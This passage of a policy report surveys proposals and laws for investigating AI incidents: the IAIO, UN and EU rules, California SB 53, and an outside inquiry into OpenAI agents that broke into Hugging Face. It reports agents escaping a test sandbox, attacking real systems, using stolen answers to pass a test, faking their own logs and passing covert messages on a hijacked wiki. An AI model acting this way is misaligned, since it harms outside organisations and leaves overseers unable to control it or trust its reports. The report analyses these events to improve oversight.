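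The IAIO could audit State A's regulator to check whether it still met the standards, but the audit could end without anyone learning why the agent deleted the backups. The main sanction, withdrawing certification, would also be far too severe for the purpose, because it would shut every AI company in State A out of the certified markets. The board seems unlikely to do that over an incident at one port.

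If State A were a small country that had asked the IAIO to monitor its companies, IAIO staff would already know the company and might be well placed to investigate, but they would also be the people who had missed the problem.

Trager and colleagues describe how the United Kingdom stopped all flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh's airport after a Metrojet charter flight from the resort crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015. Citing a senior British aviation safety official, they write that in such cases ICAO may step in "to investigate and make proposals". ICAO would investigate how a country that falls short of the standards can improve, not what caused the crash.

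The IAIO could fill this gap by refusing to certify any state that lacked an independent investigation authority or would not admit investigators from countries harmed by an incident. The trade restrictions would then give states a reason to comply.

The evidence that Trager and colleagues offer for their approach also gives some support to including an investigative role. They note that worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of the Chicago Convention, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. But if the ICAO system contributed too, part of its contribution presumably came from Annex 13, which covers accident investigation and has no counterpart in the IAIO.

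### Four bodies and eight functions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that an international body might perform: supporting safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, distributing access to it, setting standards, helping states to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper groups these functions into four possible institutions. Incident investigation is not among the eight, though each institution would be of some use to an investigator.

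| Proposed body | Precedents | Main work | What an investigator could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Scientific assessments | Independent experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO, IAEA, FATF | Standards, and possibly monitoring | Access to regulators, perhaps to data centres |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Sharing advanced AI with countries that lack it | AI tools for detecting failures in deployed systems |
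| AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Technical safety research | Researchers with access to advanced models |

The Governance Organization is the closest to an investigator. Ho and colleagues describe several ways it might monitor compliance. The least intrusive is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger option is to follow ICAO and FATF, which check whether governments have adopted the rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. The most intrusive is to find and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that it may be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

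They raise three further difficulties. International standards take years to write, while AI changes within months. States may not want to join. And billions of people already use AI, so the organisation would struggle to decide which systems were dangerous enough to concern it. They suggest working with faster expert bodies, starting with a small group of leading states where risks are urgent, and offering members access to technology or computing power.

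Some of these problems would be easier for an incident investigator. It can begin work without a finished standard, because its task is to establish what happened. Its scope is also somewhat easier to define, since it can choose cases by the harm done without deciding in advance which models are risky. Getting states to join would be just as hard.

Ho, Trager and Allison Carnegie of Columbia University co-wrote both this paper and the IAIO proposal. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write this paper, and two Microsoft employees helped write the proposal. These ties don't make the analysis wrong, but they mean the two papers aren't independent support for leaving investigation out.

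### Forty-nine proposals

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new international AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. Four roughly match the bodies in the table. The other three are forums where states reach political agreement, agencies that enforce restrictions, and institutions for "stabilization and emergency response".

An incident investigator would fit best under the emergency model, for which Maas and Villalobos found relatively few proposals. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, which would coordinate national regulators to keep rapid change in AI from destabilising international politics. Another proposal was for an observatory to help governments prepare for the effects of new technology. The review suggests two precedents that AI researchers had overlooked: the World Health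 Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency and the 1986 convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents. Both are procedures for raising the alarm, so another body would still have to investigate the cause.

Several proposals under other models also deal with incidents. One borrows the "red notice" from Interpol, the international police organisation. A technical secretariat would warn governments about a dangerous AI system, and developers could contest the warning before an arbitration board. A similar right of appeal would suit an incident investigation body, since a published finding can ruin a product. Another proposal, an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, covers military systems and is based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would reduce the risk that an accident involving an autonomous weapon starts a larger conflict,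 partly by making it clearer whether a human had intended the incident.

The review mentions a National Algorithms Safety Board, an idea Shneiderman had promoted since 2017, as an example of what a single country could do by itself instead of building international institutions.

Later designs kept the emphasis on prevention. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025) calls for the European Union to lead a new body whose core mission would be to prevent catastrophes from highly autonomous AI or the misuse of frontier systems.

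### A global AI observatory

In *The world needs a global AI observatory*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues argued that governments cannot regulate what they don't understand, and that much about AI is opaque, "often deliberately". They proposed an observatory modelled on the IPCC, which gives governments scientific information and leaves policy to them. Incidents were at the top of their list for the observatory.

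The observatory's first task would be to create a standardised global database of incidents. Each entry would record what happened, what the AI system was for, how people were using it, and how its developer had trained and evaluated it. The observatory would also keep a register of the most important AI systems, judged by how many people they affected, how many hours people spent with them and how much was at stake. It would study AI's effects on fields such as health care and the labour market, and publish an annual report.

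Training and evaluation details would make this database more useful than the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press. But developers hold those details, and Mulgan and colleagues do not explain how the observatory would get them from an unwilling company. They do propose incentives for whistleblowers, modelled on those the US government offers to employees who report illegal or harmful conduct. These would bring in some of what companies leave out, but only if someone were willing to risk their job.

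The climate comparison is also weaker than it seems. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but Maas and Villalobos cite researchers who warn that companies would often restrict the data available to a similar panel for digital technology. An observatory without the power to demand evidence might therefore count incidents well but struggle to explain them.

### The UN advisory body

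In October 2023 Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. According to the United Nations, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. The United Nations (2024) released the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI was asked to consider the functions, form and timeline of a new international AI agency, and its members decided not to recommend one. After consultations around the world, they wrote in their report that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. Member states had shown little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The members also limited themselves to what the UN, given its shortcomings, could realistically achieve within a year.

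They proposed a looser arrangement, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards and a fund to give poorer countries access to AI. A small office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate these. None of them would investigate incidents. The members thought governments might eventually use the policy dialogue to share information about incidents that existing agencies could not handle, as they share information about nuclear safety through the IAEA and disease outbreaks through the World Health Organization.

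The members did, however, describe what an agency might do if governments ever wanted one. Their list of possible functions includes "receiving and investigating reports of incidents or misuses, and reporting on serious breaches". This is the clearest proposal for an international investigator among the designs discussed here, but it is one bullet point, and the members did not recommend the agency. The bullet point does not specify who could start an inquiry, what evidence the agency could compel or what it would publish.

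The wording also combines investigation with enforcement, which aviation keeps separate. The same list would have the agency verify that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate accountability for harm. A company would therefore have to assume that anything it told the investigators might be used for enforcement.

The members named some developments that might justify an agency, including the possibility that someone was about to build an AI system that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of one that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. But they also warned that AI moves so fast that a response may come too late if it waits for a threat to emerge. They proposed continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue to avoid being surprised. However, scientists who assess published evidence are poorly placed to notice a near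 miss inside a company, which may be the best warning available. This is an argument for starting with investigation and adding the other powers later, if at all.

### Objections to the nuclear and aviation models

Critics objected to the nuclear comparison almost at once. In June 2023 Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, complained that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about regulation. The UN advisory body later gave practical reasons to doubt the analogy. Nuclear technology depends on specific materials, and states control much of the equipment. The IAEA's bargain covers weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI-based weapons may be neither.

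Ho and colleagues partly addressed the problem of finding hidden AI programmes by arguing that training advanced AI still takes so much computing power that large projects may be possible to track. An accident investigator would face a smaller problem, because it wouldn't have to search for hidden programmes. A closed port or a crashed power grid is hard to miss, but the investigator would still depend on reports or whistleblowers to learn of near misses.

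Another objection is that the IAEA took decades to become effective. It was founded in 1957, set out its first safeguards in 1961, took a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Maas and Villalobos, who collected this criticism, note that an AI body may not have that long. Trager and colleagues could reply that the Chicago Convention took a month to negotiate, but they concede that many negotiations last much longer, particularly when the parties want different things.

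They criticised the nuclear model because the IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, where the process is slow and highly political. They proposed letting national regulators act instead. An investigator that only published causes and recommendations would mostly avoid this problem, though governments could still dispute its findings.

The most serious objection for an investigator concerns secrecy. States are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and an AI investigator would want the material that companies guard most closely. Trager and colleagues looked at how the IAEA handled intelligence after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had secret nuclear sites. The agency restricted the material to a few employees, made them sign nondisclosure agreements, punished leaks and let governments brief its director general in private. Trager and colleagues expected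 similar measures to help with AI but not to solve the problem. Investigators of a single incident could perhaps go further and replay the agent's run on the company's own machines, so that the model's weights stayed there.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list, including AI's many civilian uses, the role of private companies and the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. She argues that a comparison can be useful without being close, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states and warnings from policies that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't show that an IAEA for AI would work, and Hatz doesn't claim that it does.

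The aviation model has fewer critics. The UN advisory body called it imperfect because aircraft are a mature technology, civilian flying is easy to separate from military flying, and nearly every country already has an aviation regulator. Trager and colleagues had tried to deal with the military problem by covering only civilian AI, which leaves awkward cases such as a commercial model that an army also uses. They also presumed that the leading AI states were starting to set up regulators, without which the IAIO would have nothing to certify.

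Nabil argued in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that AI raises problems too varied for one organisation, and that the UN's members are too divided to agree on its priorities. The Carnegie Endowment expected several overlapping institutions to emerge instead. An incident investigator could be one of these institutions, since its job is much narrower than that of the agencies Nabil considered.

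### The Athens dialogue

By the end of 2025 the discussion had turned from designing agencies to handling incidents. On 4 December 2025 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, brought together 36 experts from 12 countries for a closed session in London, part of an annual conference, the Athens Roundtable. The experts included people from the OECD, UNESCO, AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, published in 2026, presents the ideas that drew notable support, though not necessarily consensus.

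The participants described the obstacles an investigator would face. After an incident, investigators often cannot tell which AI system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else it was running. The developer knows how the model behaves, and the company that deployed it knows what happened to the users, but their contracts usually keep each from seeing the other's data, so each can plausibly blame the other. Companies also use their most capable models internally before release. Dangerous behaviour may first appear during this period, but no outsider has a right to the records.

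They also saw a mismatch between expertise and authority. AI safety institutes understand the models but cannot enforce anything, and they depend on companies' goodwill for early access. Regulators have legal powers but often lack the technical knowledge to use them. The session recommended keeping the two roles separate and creating formal channels between them.

Most participants favoured some kind of cross-border system, because a single incident can involve several countries. Others replied that countries differ too much in their tolerance for risk and capacity to manage it. As a compromise, the recommendations would connect national systems without making them identical. They include shared collections of incident reports, secure channels between governments and common reporting standards, which the international network of AI safety institutes would help to develop. They also include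 safe harbours from competition law, so that companies could tell each other about failures.

The Future Society wrote of an urgent need to "detect, investigate and learn from" AI incidents, but its recommendations leave the search for root causes to the companies. After an incident, each company would review its own models and operations and report its findings and planned changes. The recommendations do not include an international investigator or an independent national one.

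## Laws that require reports but not independent investigation, 2024 to 2026

The Athens recommendations left companies to find the root causes of their own incidents, and laws so far mostly do the same. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority, but none has set up an independent body to investigate those incidents.

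Some researchers who argued for incident reporting also wanted investigation. In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government's technology department to build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database. Using an existing department would have been quicker than founding a new agency, but this department also promotes the AI industry.

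In 2021, CSET asked the US government to help companies share information about accidents. In 2024, its researchers Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed a hybrid system of mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. In 2025, they listed what a mandatory report should contain, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data about the system and the circumstances in which it failed. An authority with such reports could compare incidents far better than a reader of newspaper articles can, but the company would still be writing the account of its own failure.

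### An incident regime in three phases

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US law under which a government agency would investigate incidents involving frontier models after their public release. The proposal borrows from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents. It covers only extreme threats, such as a large cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or an AI system that escapes human control.

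In the first phase, before release, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technical user who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If such a user found an exploitable flaw with the model's help, the developer would have to report it, even if nobody had attacked anything.

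This definition includes near misses and avoids arguments over how much damage is enough. Its weakness is that the developer writes the claims, and few events would clearly contradict a vague case. Someone outside the company would therefore need to read the cases critically before any incident.

In the second phase, the developer notifies the agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency can coordinate an emergency response to limit the harm.

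In the third phase, the investigation, the agency would have extensive "black-box" access (giving the model inputs and studying its outputs) and some "white-box" access to the model's internal workings. It would also see relevant documents and technical results. Ortega warned that no tool could reliably explain a model's output from its internals, and he wanted white-box access mainly to speed up the black-box work. Once the agency had found the cause, it could order all relevant developers to make improvements, including those that had not had an incident.

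In aviation, the FAA has the power to issue binding orders, and the NTSB does not. The NTSB's long campaign for cockpit traffic alerts shows why the designer of a new system might want investigators to have that power. But engineers would know that whatever they told Ortega's investigators could lead to orders against their employer. And if a fix the agency had ordered failed, the agency would have to investigate its own decision.

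Ortega also limited the regime to publicly released models, though he noted that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for models they use internally. This limit mattered in 2026, when the best-known incident of the year began inside a company, during a test that included an unreleased model.

### The records an investigator would need

Even an agency with all of Ortega's powers would need to know what to ask for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies what to ask for when an incident involves an AI agent. It builds on the methods that aviation and other industries use to trace an accident from one person's mistake back to the conditions and management decisions behind it.

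They sort the possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, the way it learned from feedback, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives every time) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the job at hand, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing false information.
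- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come last in the chain and usually have causes in the other two groups.

An agent might send a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions to do so. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and weak filtering of what the agent reads is a system factor. The operator could block the page, but the developer would have to fix the filter.

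Ezell and colleagues want three kinds of information to tell such causes apart: activity logs, system documentation and access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. In the previous section's invented example, a cargo agent deleted a port's customs records and then the backups. Its activity logs would contain the user's request, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). They might show that the agent mistook the backups for duplicates. The system documentation might show that the agent's instructions put clearing the backlog above everything else, and investigators with access to the system could test that explanation by running the agent again. The information about its tools might show that the storage software permitted the agent to delete files it had no reason to touch.

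Outsiders may be unable to identify the cause of an incident without these records. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, but someone who saw only the conversations could just as easily have blamed the training data. Even full access doesn't guarantee an answer. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, the company could only suggest that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together caused the problem.

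Public incident reports rarely include records such as an agent's chain of thought or browsing history. The reports rely on press coverage and voluntary submissions, and companies have good reasons to withhold these records, which may expose users' private information and product details. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a report should include from what developers and the companies using their agents should keep and give to investigators on request. The second list is more important for an investigator because a report can follow later, but nobody can reconstruct a log that a company never kept, as the Cyber Safety Review Board found when it asked Microsoft how hackers had stolen its key.

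Investigators would also have to verify the logs. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide the behaviour instead. In the Hugging Face breach, according to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer would therefore need to keep at least one set of records that its agents could not alter.

### Two reporting duties in the European Union

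The EU's AI Act has two separate rules on incidents. One of them, Article 55, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, sets specific deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a company has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

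The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It also runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, through which it could learn of some incidents that the companies do not report.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets into a school. In the text adopted in 2024, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. The provider must report it within 15 days to the authorities of the country where it happened. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

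The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is the closest these laws come to the rule that whoever holds a crashed aircraft must preserve it, but no independent team examines what the provider has preserved.

Article 73 will have little effect for some time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems, on which the article depends, until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. It adds that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act, because the category depends largely on the use a provider intends. A general office agent that wiped a company's records might therefore fall outside Article 73.

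Where the Act does apply to agents, responsibility for them is spread across several companies. One may build the model, another may turn it into an agent and a third may deploy it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules based on disclosure by each provider do not solve this problem. An incident report from the model's developer may describe the model accurately but omit the tool that let it do the damage. An outside investigator could collect evidence from all three companies. The Act also divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office.

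Neither article requires anyone to publish an account of what caused an incident.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

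*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the laws' threshold for catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). The fourth doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

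Under the agreement that Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025, developers in New York would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. An office within the state's financial regulator would oversee the developers. The New York law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not cover incidents in 2026.

According to Arnold and Llerena, these reports need to contain little more than the date and a brief summary, far less than the logs and documents that Ezell and colleagues describe. In California the report goes to the state, not the public, and is exempt from public records requests, according to Sidley's copy of the bill. From 2027 the emergency services office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information. It sends this report to the Legislature and the Governor, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces.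 The office may also accept compliance with federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, even if those rules do not require a report to the state.

A company that knows its report will stay confidential has less reason to argue that an incident falls below the reporting threshold. But SB 53 has no protection comparable to the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits, and the state can penalise a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. The Attorney General enforces those penalties, according to O'Melveny.

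Arnold and Llerena also object that some of the state laws limit the sharing of assessments that companies give a state about the risks of using their own models internally. They argue that these assessments are among the most likely sources of information about national security, where the federal government has most of the expertise, and that they are less useful if they stay "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

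### A breach below the threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. At a California State Assembly committee hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

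Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the three harm categories did not apply, leaving only deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats it as settled that this category did not apply either, because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, and their reading seems closer to the text of the law. The exclusion applies to evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack a prepared target. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not planned for the agents to attack a real company.

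They find the other two conditions harder to meet. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving OpenAI or may only show agents using every means available to finish a task. The incident also caused little financial damage and no injuries, far less than the mass harm in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, even if it shows what such agents can do.

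A developer would need to know a great deal about an incident to settle these points, and the report is supposed to give the state that knowledge. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law has the order backwards. The developer is also the first to decide whether its own incident qualifies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the state receives no reports, it cannot easily tell whether there were no incidents or developers failed to report them.

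The public learned of the breach from Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own test five days later. KQED contrasts the case with California's data breach rules, which require a hacked company to disclose the loss, but no equivalent rule requires an AI developer to tell the public that its model did the hacking.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener has an obvious interest in this claim, and he was running for Congress when he made it. But SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, whether or not a company had reported anything, and SB 53 dropped that requirement. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had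 asked the state to toughen the law, which it had once opposed.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an incident could teach the government or the public. A company would have to report loss of control, deception, an unexpected ability in a field such as hacking or biology, or a failure of its security. The rules would also cover models that a company uses internally, since those are often its most capable and may run with fewer safeguards. To keep the burden reasonable, a company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later, and it could report less urgent matters periodically.

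Arnold and Llerena also want authorities to have investigative powers, because nobody can list in advance every detail that will matter. They ask how hard it was to escape from the test environment in the Hugging Face breach, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. An accident investigator would ask much the same questions, and a form that the company fills in within 15 days is unlikely to answer them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that outside auditors could do this fact-finding, but they do not propose a separate investigation board.

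Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of the law in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They see it as a first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check the companies' claims, and they expect the evidence it produces to inform later laws. But they conclude that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Events in the summer of 2026 support this conclusion, since none of the public evidence about the best-known case came from the state's reporting system.

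### The hijacked wiki

A second OpenAI incident led to a report in Europe. For two months in the spring of 2026, the company's agents used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted in ways the company did not intend. It also promised a framework for disclosing such events. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before saying anything.

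OpenAI then filed an incident report with the Commission. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed receiving it and said that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the planned remedies. He would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the standard of "without undue delay".

It is also unclear which duty the company was fulfilling. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so the deadlines in the code of practice do not obviously apply. The Next Web points to another gap, since the duties in Article 55 start when a developer places a model on the market and OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents on the wiki also used an unreleased model.

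Any system of self-reporting misses incidents that the company has not noticed, and OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the takeover. An investigator that could open a case based on outside researchers' findings would not have had to wait for OpenAI to report it.

### The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its new powers within weeks. On 1 September, it announced that it had sent information requests to dozens of companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

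Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

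The European Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

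The AI Office has far stronger powers than the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which in the Microsoft case could only ask repeatedly for a correction. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists two that an accident investigator would want. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand information, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary and help from independent experts. Companies that refuse or give incomplete or misleading answers risk a fine.

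But the AI Office would use these powers to decide whether a company broke the law, and such an inquiry can begin to differ from a safety investigation early on.

The AI Act may not cover the Hugging Face case, because it exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act does not make clear what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. If they are right, the Office might have to drop the case before anyone has established the cause. An accident board would not have to stop, because the incident itself would give it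 the authority to investigate.

The risk of punishment also affects what a company tells a regulator. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under that threat, lawyers will check each answer, and an engineer who suspects that a colleague ignored a warning has reason to keep quiet. But the Commission can also fine a company for misleading answers, and this may well get more information from a company determined to reveal nothing than an appeal to shared safety would.

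A regulator can also end a case without explaining the incident to anyone else. The Commission may accept a promise to improve security, or impose a fine for a late report, and other developers would learn little about how to prevent the same failure. Article 78 of the Act lets the EU share confidential information, but only with the governments of countries that have signed agreements to protect it. Arnold and Llerena urged the United States to use this provision, since the AI Office may soon receive reports that matter to American security.

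The American inquiries are further along and even more clearly about enforcement. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that by 2 October his office had served an investigative subpoena for more details about the security of the company's models. On 16 November, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that Bonta had sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the breach.

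The lawsuit may bring out evidence that OpenAI did not have to hand over under SB 53. It also gives the company a strong reason to dispute any account of the cause that would help the state win. A settlement could end the case before a court decides what happened.

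## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach, 2026

Before California's Attorney General opened his investigation in September 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had invited them, and they had no legal powers. Their inquiry is a practical test of how much investigators can learn when they rely on a company's consent.

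The breach began while OpenAI was running a routine test with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to its technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

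OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents were involved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to trace the intrusion to its agents.

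### The terms of the inquiry

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its technical report.

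OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts it supplied dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
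6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

The first six questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which could shift some responsibility from the company to the benchmark. The question was still fair, because the benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

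METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits to analyse the evidence with OpenAI's models. It valued the credits at about $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It also limited the public report to quoting 30 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators' private version for OpenAI had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others in the public one. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed structure, emphasis and tone in response.

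In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether it thought OpenAI had removed anything important without the text acknowledging it. METR wrote that OpenAI had not. The acknowledged cuts include some information about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which could help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

### From two days to six

The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more and received another 200. A full copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate arrived late on the last day. The investigators warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material.

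On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to publish sooner without it, if they could describe the gaps in the data. OpenAI chose the faster option, saying the full data would take substantial extra time to assemble, and invited them back to clear up their questions about the existing data.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators checked how complete their evidence was. They took 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the agent for only three of these. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

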